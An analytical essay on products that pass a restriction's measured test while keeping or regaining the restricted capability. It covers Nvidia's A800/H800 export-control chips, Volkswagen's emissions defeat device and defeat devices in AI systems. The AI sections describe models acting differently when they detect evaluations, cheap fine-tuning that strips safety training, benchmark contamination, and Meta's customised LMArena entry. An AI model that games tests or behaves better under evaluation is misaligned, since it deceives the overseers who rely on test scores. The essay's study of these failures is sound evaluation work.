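# Products that pass a restriction's checks and keep or regain the restricted capability

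## What a restriction measures and what it is meant to limit

US export rules issued in October 2022 required a licence for powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip reached that speed. That year Nvidia began making the A800 for customers in China, with a speed of 400 gigabytes per second, so it could sell the new chip there without a licence.

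Many restrictions on technology rely on a test. A government or company that wants to keep a capability from certain users or uses picks a quantity or behaviour it can check, the measured criterion, and allows whatever passes. For an AI model, the criterion may be the amount of computation used to train it or how often it refuses harmful requests. For chips, Nvidia described one of its products as meeting the US government's "clear test for reduced export control" in a statement to Reuters, printed by The Express Tribune. A chip or model can pass the check and still have the restricted capability, or regain it later.

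### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many simple calculations at once. The most common type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was originally designed for computer graphics. No single chip can train a leading AI model in a useful time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

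Operators join those chips into a cluster. Each chip does its share of the calculation, then has to pass its results to other chips over a link called the interconnect before the next step can start. If the interconnect is slow, chips sit idle, and a cluster of a hundred chips does much less than a hundred times the work of one.

A model is a network of simple processing units produced by training. Each connection in the network has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the outputs improve. A finished model is therefore a large file. Some developers keep the file private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter.

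The first stage of training gives a model broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on much smaller sets of examples, to make it better at some task or change how it responds. In safety training, for example, they fine-tune the model to refuse requests for help with things like biological weapons. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again for a different purpose.

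A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers and users surround it with software, called a scaffold, that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the system built on it. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Testing the model alone can miss much of what the system can do.

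### Why regulators measure a stand-in

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said its October 2022 chip rule was meant to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence collection and surveillance. Customs officers can't tell by inspecting a chip whether it will contribute to nuclear weapons development, so the bureau set two technical thresholds. The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also reached 4,800 on a scale of computing power. That scale multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Because the rule required both conditions, a maker could take a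 chip outside it by bringing either figure below its threshold.

Both figures are easy to obtain. Under a technical note in the rule, exporters must use the highest values that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Anyone can look these up before a sale, so the seller, the customs office and a competitor should all reach the same answer. Even so, some companies that had to comply told the bureau that there were several ways to calculate the computing figure, and one objected that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rejected the second complaint but accepted the first, and replaced the calculation with a more tightly defined one, total processing performance. Pressure from the people who must apply a rule tends to lead to fewer and simpler numbers, which may measure the regulator's concern less closely.

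For AI models the usual stand-in is training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. An A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so reaching the EU threshold in a week would take roughly 53,000 of them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the measure because a developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it. They concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are already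 an imperfect proxy for the risk it poses, and that training compute is a less direct proxy but much easier to measure.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to evade as a stand-in for capability, because a developer who cuts it will generally end up with a less capable model. This relationship holds for a given design and training method, but more efficient methods gradually weaken it. Work done after the main training run also weakens it. By the estimates they cite, this later work can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the operations performed. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, might then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ or more. Heim and Koessler would still leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because many downstream developers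 fine-tune the same model and someone would have to measure the compute again each time.

### Notation and an invented example

The measured criterion gives a product x a value m(x), and the product passes if m(x) is at or below a threshold t. The regulator cares about c(x), the restricted capability that the product has in the form that is checked.

People can change products. Let R_b(x) stand for all the forms that someone could give x by spending at most b, where b may cover money, labour or computing time. The set includes x itself, since leaving a product alone costs nothing. The most capable form in the set has capability

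C_b(x) = max { c(y) : y in R_b(x) }

and the restoration gap is C_b(x) − c(x). The gap can never be negative, and it can only stay level or grow as b grows. A figure for it therefore means little until somebody states the budget. Nor should the budget be so large that it would buy the same capability without x, because then the gap reflects the buyer's wealth more than anything about the product.

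Suppose a rule forbids the sale of computing cards that deliver more than 50 units of work per second. A manufacturer builds cards that deliver 40. Each one passes and does deliver 40, so m(x) = c(x) = 40. A buyer links eight of them. Together they could deliver 320 units per second, but they lose a fifth of that waiting for one another, so the cluster delivers 256.

If a card costs $10,000 and the equipment to link up to eight cards costs another $10,000, a buyer who already has one card needs $80,000 to buy seven more and the linking equipment. At that budget, C_b(x) is 256 and the restoration gap is 216. With $40,000, the buyer can link four cards, which deliver 128 units at the same efficiency, so the gap is 88. With less than $20,000, there is no gap because the buyer cannot afford both a second card and the equipment to link it.

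Efficiency matters as much as the number of cards. If a slow interconnect cut it from 80% to 25%, the eight cards would deliver 80 units. A limit on interconnect speed affects efficiency, so it is partly a limit on what a buyer can build from many chips.

In the example, the buyer restores a capability that no single card had. A restriction can also fail when nothing is restored, because the card already had the capability when it was checked and the criterion did not count it. Suppose the regulator wants to keep every buyer below 100 units on one task, and three cards all pass the check.

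| Invented card | m(x) | c(x) | C_b(x) at $80,000 | Restoration gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be linked | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | The restriction works |
| Can be linked | 40 | 40 | 256 | 216 | Restored capability |
| Cannot be linked, but has a second processor that the test does not count | 40 | 120 | 120 | 0 | Retained capability |

The third card has a restoration gap of zero but defeats the restriction as sold. An inspector who looked for tampering would find none. Retained capability therefore needs its own test, which compares c(x) with the level the regulator wants to prevent. A product can both retain too much capability and regain more.

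### Four routes to the capability

**Designing around the measure** happens before the check, usually at the manufacturer. The maker lowers m(x) while giving up as little of c(x) as possible, which leaves retained capability. Fortune (2024) reported that chip companies responded to the 2022 rule this way. A year after the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside it offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

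**Unlocking** happens after the sale, when the user removes a limit that a setting or piece of software placed on a capability physically present in the product. Rule-writers can anticipate some of this. The 2022 chip rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a maker could not avoid the rule with a software limit that a customer could reverse. In the notation, those words extend the check from x to a few of the other forms in R_b(x).

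**Modifying** changes the product itself. With AI models this mostly means fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one case in which less than $200 of computation undid a large model's safety training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure close to the restoration gap. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is the difference between this estimate for the model as released and the estimate after its safeguards are removed.

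A hypothetical model that answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90% without changing its knowledge, the score rises to 0.63. The capability counts as restored because the knowledge was in the weights throughout, but safety training had blocked its use. Dombrowski and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models typically test only the safety-trained version. In this example, they would see only the 0.035 score. The restoration gap is the broader of the two concepts because it also covers buyers who teach a model something new or add to it from outside.

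**Combining** joins products without changing any of them. Examples include the eight linked cards and a model with a scaffold and a set of tools. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second criterion, performance density, which divides a chip's computing power by its area. It did so to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match the restricted ones. Combining is hard to catch with any rule that examines products one at a time, because each product may pass on its own.

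### Goodhart's law

Part of this is familiar from economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the relation between those measures and inflation had broken down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts this history and gives the popular 1997 version of the law, which says that once people target a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it used to track.

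In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse mathematically what happens to an intended goal when somebody optimises a proxy for it. They find that the outcome depends largely on how the discrepancy between goal and proxy is distributed, and they construct a case in which extreme discrepancies are relatively frequent and over-optimisation occurs. Threshold design fits this analysis well, because a manufacturer that searches among all the designs with m(x) below t for the one with the highest c(x) is searching for the design whose capability the criterion most understates.

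The law does not cover changes made after the check. It predicts trouble when a measure and a goal that apply to the same object diverge. In the example of the linked cards, the two never diverged, because each card measured 40 and delivered 40. The 256 units came from a cluster built after the inspector tested the card. A more accurate test of the single card would have given the same result.

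## How lawful redesign differs from cheating a test

The maker of the 40-unit computing cards did not trick the inspector, because each card performed the same in the customer's office as on the test bench. Suppose the maker had built a 120-unit card with a hidden switch that held it at 40 whenever an inspector connected it. The inspector would still record 40, but the customer would get a card three times as powerful as the test showed.

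Threshold design means openly designing a product to fall just inside a published limit, as Nvidia did with the A800. A defeat device is a concealed mechanism that makes a product behave better during tests than in normal use. A removable limit restricts the product, but someone can switch it off after the sale, as some owners of Nvidia graphics cards did with a limiter on cryptocurrency mining. Plain evasion leaves the product unchanged and gets around the check, as when a smuggler ships a forbidden chip under false papers.

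Four questions separate these practices.

| | Is the tested product the one sold? | Does it detect the test? | Does anyone conceal anything? | Who restores the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold design | Yes | No | No | Nobody needs to if the product retained it; otherwise the buyer, by modifying or combining products |
| Defeat device | Yes, hidden mechanism included | Yes | The maker hides the mechanism | The maker, whose mechanism acts once the test is over |
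| Removable limit | Yes, until somebody changes it | No | Usually not | The buyer or a third party |
| Plain evasion | Often nobody tests it at all | No | The seller or buyer hides the goods or their destination | Nobody, because the product never lost it |

No single one of these questions is enough to identify every cheat. Comparing the tested product with the one on sale would have cleared Volkswagen, whose test cars ran the same hidden software as its customers' cars. Looking for test detection would miss a maker that sends the inspector a specially prepared sample. Removable limits are the hardest to classify, because the judgment depends partly on what the maker knows. A maker that expects customers to lift the limit, and quietly makes this easy, has arguably concealed something even if every figure it publishes is accurate.

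### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the United States, it must submit laboratory test results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and receive a certificate. In the test, the car runs through a published sequence of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The test measures several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to ground-level ozone and fine particles.

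In a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted how it had passed this test. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market, where stricter NOx standards would take effect the next year. Their supervisors realised they could not design a diesel that both met the standards and attracted enough buyers. Employees therefore wrote software to detect the test, borrowing the idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in about November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

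The software could recognise the official test by checking whether the car was following one of the speed sequences that regulators had published. According to EPA's list of inputs, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, it also checked the position of the steering wheel, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. When the inputs matched a test, the car ran in a "dyno" mode that met the NOx standard. Otherwise it ran in a mode that made the emission controls much less effective. In cars with a 3.0-litre engine, the software injected less of the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust, so drivers could go further between services and the car needed only a small tank, which left more room for luggage.

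In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Volkswagen engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could withstand for long. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to dyno mode only after recognising a test. They also made recognition more reliable by using the steering angle, since drivers don't turn the steering wheel when a car is tested on rollers. A supervisor approved this in about April 2013. Volkswagen later installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance, and told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

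That same spring, researchers at West Virginia University were testing three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. According to CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, had commissioned the work to show European legislators that low-NOx diesels were feasible, not to catch cheats. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's award at about $69,000.

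Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. WVU Today identified both as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, and the car with the worst road results emitted only 0.022 grams per kilometre in the laboratory, so it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road.

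A road figure above the limit does not by itself prove cheating. The third car mostly stayed at or below the limit, yet exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly rural route. Cold starts, however, could not explain the gap between road and laboratory figures. Engines usually emit more NOx after a cold start, and only the laboratory test included one, so the road figures should have been lower. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars, and it took another sixteen months to establish the cause of the gap.

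Volkswagen spent most of that time giving regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical issues, and offering repairs that kept the software secret. California's Air Resources Board ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions, told the board that some cars treated emissions differently when tested on a dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September.

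According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008, which EPA alleged could emit NOx at up to 40 times the standard. The total later rose to about 590,000 vehicles, including those with the larger engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

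The US legal definition of a defeat device, set out in Volkswagen's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, covers more than mechanisms that recognise tests. Manufacturers must describe and justify every element of a car's design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and uses it to adjust the emission controls. Such an element is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving, unless the standard test substantially covers the conditions in which this happens or the car needs the element to start or to avoid damage or an accident. An element that shut down the emission controls in cold weather could therefore be a defeat device even if it did not recognise tests. So could one that the manufacturer had openly described, if EPA rejected the justification.

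### Ferrara's definition for AI systems

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term "defeat device" to AI. It defines the term by three elements: a discriminator, a feature that separates test conditions from ordinary use; a concealed swap, a change in behaviour tied to that feature; and a gap between the results in the two settings.

In symbols, M is the model and φ is its score on the stated pass criterion. The feature π equals 1 when an input has it and 0 when it does not. The model receives one distribution of inputs during evaluation and another during deployment, which means ordinary use. M has a defeat device if some measurable π meets all of these conditions:

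- P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π). The feature is more common, or less common, in tests than in use.
- M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operators declare that π triggers the change.
- E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0. The average score in tests exceeds the average score in use by at least some positive amount Δ.

Ferrara distinguishes the stated criterion from the intended one, the property the evaluator wants to measure. A system with a defeat device satisfies the stated criterion but defeats the intended one. The definition does not require intent. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, and Ferrara classes 19 of 30 documented cases as emergent, meaning training produced the behaviour without anyone installing it.

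Volkswagen's conduct easily fits the definition. Let π be 1 when the car's speed follows a published test sequence and the steering wheel stays still, which happens in official tests but almost never on ordinary journeys. The emission controls worked differently depending on π, Volkswagen hid this, and the cars did much better on the NOx limit in the laboratory than on the road. Cars that stayed in dyno mode on the road in 2012 had wrongly detected a test, but they still fit the definition because π only has to be more common in tests than elsewhere.

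### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025. Meta reported in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. That version took second place, but developers could not download it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). LMArena then added the public version, which came 32nd according to a social media post quoted in the same article. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which Llama 4 consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

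The gap is clear, but the discriminator is harder to identify because Ferrara's conditions describe one model behaving in two ways, and Meta had two models. Ferrara treats the routing as the discriminator, since questions from LMArena went to the experimental version while the public got the other one. This works only if M stands for Meta's whole release, including its choice of which model to send where. Neither model needed to detect anything, because Meta knew where it was submitting its entry.

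It is even more doubtful that Meta concealed the customisation. Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of the entry, and its Llama website described the tested version as optimised for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, though Meta gave no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to win human preference, and announced a policy change. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the results fake.

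A later remark by Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, suggests a wider practice. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

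Whether Maverick meets the second condition depends on how complete a declaration must be. A simpler question is whether Meta submitted the same model it offered to users. It did not, and it only partly disclosed this. LMArena only ranks models, so Meta was not evading a restriction. But a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test by submitting a more cautious model than the one its customers use.

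### A declared refusal and a chip below the limit

Ferrara gives the example of a model that refuses a request and states that the prompt looks like an attempt to probe its safeguards. This falls outside the definition because the model discloses the trigger, so the swap is not concealed. There is also no gap between testing and ordinary use, since the developer wants the same refusal in both.

The second reason holds only if ordinary users get the same refusal as testers. A model could refuse suspected testers and help everyone else, and its developer could declare in the documentation that it responds differently to suspected tests. The declaration would take the model outside Ferrara's definition, but its test score would still mislead anyone who relied on the score without reading the documentation. US emissions law deals with this better, since EPA can reject a mechanism even when the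 manufacturer has declared it.

A chip built below a limit fails the definition for a different reason. For example, a chip with an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second might be sold under a limit of 600. It easily meets the first condition, because many features distinguish the inspector's laboratory from the customer's data centre. But none of those features changes what the chip does. It runs at 400 in both places, so there is no swap and the gap is zero.

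The chip can still defeat the purpose of the restriction. A defeat device makes the measured value m(x) better in a test than in use. With threshold design, m(x) is the same everywhere, and the maker exploits the gap between m(x) and c(x). Suppose a training run takes 100 days on restricted chips and 110 days on the redesigned ones. An inspector could measure the new chips at the customer's site every day and find 400 each time, while the customer finished the run ten days later than on the restricted chips. Comparing laboratory results with results in use, which exposed Volkswagen, would show no difference.

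Ferrara remarks that defeat devices satisfy the stated criterion while defeating the intended one. The remark applies equally to this chip, since makers can achieve that result with or without deception.

### Whether benchmark contamination belongs

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. Contamination occurs when some of those questions get into a model's training data, so the model partly memorizes the answers. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device in which this memorization serves as an implicit discriminator.

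Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and 40 of them were in the training data. The model answers 95% of those 40 correctly and 60% of the others, so it scores 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74. Users almost never ask those 40 questions, so in ordinary use the model gets about 60% right. Let π mark the questions that the model has seen. All of the conditions hold, because these questions are more common in the test than in ordinary use, the model answers them better, nobody has declared this, and the test score is 14 points higher than the model's accuracy in ordinary use.

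Suppose instead that none of the questions leaked, but 40 of them are simple algebra. The model answers 95% of algebra questions correctly and 60% of everything else, and its users rarely need algebra. The score is again 74 in the test and about 60 in use. If π marks algebra questions, all of the conditions hold again, unless someone has declared that the model is better at algebra. But nobody has cheated and the model has not memorised anything. The scores differ because the benchmark contains more algebra than the users' work does. Ferrara intends to exclude such mismatches, arguing that the change in behaviour does not depend on any property of the input. But the subject of a question is a property of the input, so the formal conditions include a case that Ferrara's explanation excludes.

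One remedy is to add to the definition a requirement from Ferrara's proposed detection procedure, which holds the task fixed while varying the cues that might reveal a test. The algebra case would then no longer fit the definition, because a question on another subject is a different task. Contamination would still fit, because rewording a memorised question may make the model do worse even though the task is unchanged. In this respect contamination does resemble the Volkswagen case, where turning the steering wheel had nothing to do with how clean the exhaust should be.

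The stronger objection concerns blame, because a developer can collect benchmark questions from the internet without noticing. Ferrara chose the term "defeat device" partly because it denotes a violation. He also classifies contamination as engineered, though incidentally, and recommends strict liability (liability regardless of intent) for engineered devices. Together, these choices would seem to make a developer liable for training on questions it did not know it had. Accidental contamination is better treated as a flaw in the test. A developer that deliberately trains on the answers and then presents the score as genuine is much closer to what Volkswagen did.

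Reserving the term for mechanisms that somebody knowingly hides would leave out most of the cases that Ferrara calls emergent. Evaluators need to find those cases whether or not anyone is to blame.

### Is it wrong to build up to the line?

A manufacturer accused of undermining a restriction through threshold design could defend itself with this argument:

1. A regulator that wants to forbid something must publish in advance what it forbids.
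2. The published limit states completely what the regulator forbids, so it allows any product inside the limit.
3. The maker's product is inside the limit, in use as well as in the test.
4. The maker has hidden nothing that it had a duty to disclose.
5. A maker that sells only what the rules allow, and deceives nobody, does nothing wrong.

Therefore the maker has done nothing wrong.

Premises 3 and 4 are matters of fact, and Volkswagen would satisfy neither. A chip maker that publishes accurate specifications normally satisfies both. Silence can still be a problem, because the maker may know from its own tests that the criterion badly understates what the product can do. Emissions rules create a duty to disclose such knowledge by requiring manufacturers to describe and justify each device that adjusts the emission controls, but a chip rule that requires only two numbers does not. If the regulator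 asked how well the chip performs the restricted task, however, a misleading answer would be deception.

Critics of threshold design will mostly attack premise 2. They can argue that the number is a stand-in and that the maker knows what it stands for, because the US government published its reasons for the 2022 chip rule along with the limits. On this view, if a company reads those reasons and then designs a chip to give buyers nearly everything the government wanted to withhold, it has understood the rule and set out to defeat its purpose. The result is much the same whether or not the chip has a hidden switch.

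The maker's best reply is that it needs legal certainty. Engineers can design a product to meet a numerical limit, but they can't design to the purpose behind it. If 600 is forbidden and 400 is suspiciously close, two officials might disagree about whether 300 is acceptable, and the company has to settle the design long before the first sale. Punishing products inside the limit would lose the main advantage of a number, which is that everyone can apply it the same way. The regulator can instead tighten the limit for future sales, as it did in 2023. The regulator may also have set the limit as a compromise, accepting some risk below 600 to preserve ordinary trade.

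This is a strong argument against punishing a maker after the fact under a rule that contains only a number, but it does not show that rules must ignore purpose. Volkswagen's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice let the department block any company sale or restructuring that had "the effect of circumventing or frustrating the enforcement purposes" of the agreement. Volkswagen had to give at least 30 days' notice, which gave it some certainty, but the department could also declare a breach later, at its sole discretion. One convicted company accepted those terms for a limited period. If they applied to a whole industry, makers would not know in advance what was allowed.

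The legal definition of a defeat device is a more promising compromise. It depends on whether the emission controls still work in normal driving, which is close to what the regulator cares about, and it lists in advance the acceptable reasons for them not to. A manufacturer has to use some judgement, but it knows what it has to judge.

Premise 5 is the weakest because an action the rules allow can still be wrong. Suppose the maker's own tests show that a redesigned chip does the restricted job almost as well, and the maker has good reason to expect the buyer to use the chip for that job. If the job is seriously harmful, the maker knowingly contributes to the harm, even if it describes the chip accurately. The maker might answer that a company is badly placed to judge threats to national security and should leave this to the government. That is reasonable when the maker is unsure about the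 buyer, but not when it knows how the buyer will use the chip. The maker might add that a competitor would otherwise make the sale, which explains its decision but does not justify it.

Criticizing a redesign for defeating a restriction's purpose also assumes that the purpose is good. Someone who thinks the restriction unjust or futile will see little wrong in frustrating it by lawful means. The argument for redesign can show that a maker did not cheat and, where the rule sets only a numerical limit, did not break the law. But whether the maker acted well depends on what it knew about the buyer and whether the restriction deserved respect.

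## Chips built around the 2022 limit on interconnect speed

Nvidia's A800 and H800 are well-documented cases of threshold design. Nvidia built them around a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 7 October 2022, whose chip thresholds took effect two weeks later. A chip bound for China needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 on the rule's scale of computing power and 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of interconnect speed, so a maker could avoid the requirement by lowering either number, however high the other was. The bureau would presume against granting most licences.

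The interconnect figure was the total for traffic in both directions, so 600 GB/s meant 300 GB/s out of the chip and 300 GB/s into it. It covered all the chip's inputs and outputs except those to its working memory.

The A100 only just met both conditions. Its interconnect ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia's data sheet rates the chip at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% over the threshold. On those figures, Nvidia could have taken the chip outside the rule by slightly reducing either its interconnect speed or its processing speed.

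The H100, its faster successor, left Nvidia less choice. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later published performance figures for the H800, the version of the H100 made for China. They imply a peak of about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a score of about 15,800. Nvidia would have had to give up about 70% of the H100's computing power to get its score below 4,800, but could keep all of it by slowing the interconnect instead.

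### What Nvidia changed

Nvidia sells these chips in two forms. One is a card that plugs into a standard server slot, and a bridge can join two of these cards. The other is a module, called SXM, for servers in which all the chips (eight in DeepSeek's case) connect to one another. Nvidia calls the interconnect in both forms NVLink. Reports sometimes disagree about how much interconnect speed the H800 lost, because the card and the module started from different speeds.

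| Restricted chip | Version for China | Form | NVLink speed, both directions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A800 | Card | 600 GB/s cut to 400 |
| A100 | A800 | Module | 600 GB/s cut to 400 |
| H100 | H800 | Card | 600 GB/s cut to 400 |
| H100 | H800 | Module | 900 GB/s cut to 400 |

According to Lenovo Press, the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed. The H800 card lost a third of its interconnect speed, according to figures from the reseller Integral System. The H800 module lost more than half, according to figures in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek engineers describe the hardware they used to train their model.

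The H800 was also far slower than the H100 at calculations on 64-bit numbers. Integral System lists the H800 card at 0.8 trillion such operations per second, against 24 trillion for the H100 card. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones, so the main difference for training was the H800's slower interconnect. Zhao and colleagues attribute the cuts to both interconnect speed and 64-bit performance to regulatory compliance, although the 2022 thresholds for chips did not single out 64-bit performance. The bureau had named weapons design among its concerns, and the H800 was much worse than the H100 for simulating explosions.

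Chinese sellers were advertising the A800 by early November 2022. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). Only Nvidia vouched for this, but it had good reason to be accurate, because the rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the design.

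Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. He also thought the slower link was a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. How much the downgrade matters depends on how the buyer trains its models.

### What a slow link costs in training

The government chose chip-to-chip speed as a criterion because fast links make chips suitable for the large networks that train AI models, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank cited in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023).

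In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the chips calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. The results, one number per weight, are the gradients. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then have to add their gradients together so that every copy changes in the same way. Engineers call this an all-reduce.

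Suppose eight chips each hold 10 GB of gradients, two bytes for each of five billion weights. A common method of summing the gradients across chips arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip divides its gradients into eight pieces of 1.25 GB. In the first round it sends one piece to the next chip, receives a different piece from the previous chip, and adds what it received to its own version of that piece. In the next round it passes on the sum. After seven rounds each chip holds the complete total for one piece. The chips then pass these totals around the ring for seven more rounds, until every chip has all of them.

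Each chip has then sent 14 pieces of 1.25 GB, or 17.5 GB. With n chips and S gigabytes of gradients, the amount each chip sends is

2 × (n − 1)/n × S

which stays below 2S however many chips join the ring.

A chip in the ring sends and receives at the same time, so the relevant speed is the speed in one direction, which is half the figure in the table. An H100 module can send 450 GB/s, so the transfer takes 17.5/450 seconds, or about 39 milliseconds. An H800 module can send 200 GB/s and takes about 88 milliseconds. Of the older pair, the A100 takes 58 milliseconds and the A800 takes 88, the same as the H800. Real links fall short of their rated speed. Zhao and colleagues report that the H800's link delivers about 160 of its rated 200 GB/s, which would lengthen the transfer to 109 milliseconds.

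If the chips calculate for 150 milliseconds and then exchange gradients at the rated speed, a step takes 189 milliseconds on the H100s and 238 on the H800s, so training on the H800s would take 26% longer.

### Hiding the transfer behind the calculation

The chips calculate the gradients layer by layer, starting from the model's last layer, so they can send the last layer's gradients while still calculating those of earlier layers. If the transfer overlaps completely with the calculation, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two. In the example, that is 150 milliseconds on both chips, so the H800's slower link no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

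This works only while the calculation takes at least as long as the transfer. If the calculation took 60 milliseconds, a step would last 60 milliseconds on the H100s and 88 on the H800s, 46% longer. Overlap is also never quite complete, because a chip cannot send its final gradients until it has calculated them, and managing the traffic can take up some of its processing units.

A faster chip has less time to transfer data while it calculates. The H800 calculates about three times as fast as the A800 but has the same link speed, so on the same job it has only about a third as much time for each transfer. Engineers can compensate by giving each chip more examples per step, which lengthens the calculation without changing the amount of gradient data.

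Other ways of dividing the work depend more on the speed of the link. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation of a single layer and must combine their partial results before starting the next layer, so a slow link holds up the rest of the calculation. An interconnect limit therefore slows some training methods much more than others, and a buyer can choose a method that suits the chip.

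### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as the strongest open-weight base model at the time and comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. The first and largest stage took 2.664 million of these and lasted about 54 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, excluding the cost of earlier research and trial runs.

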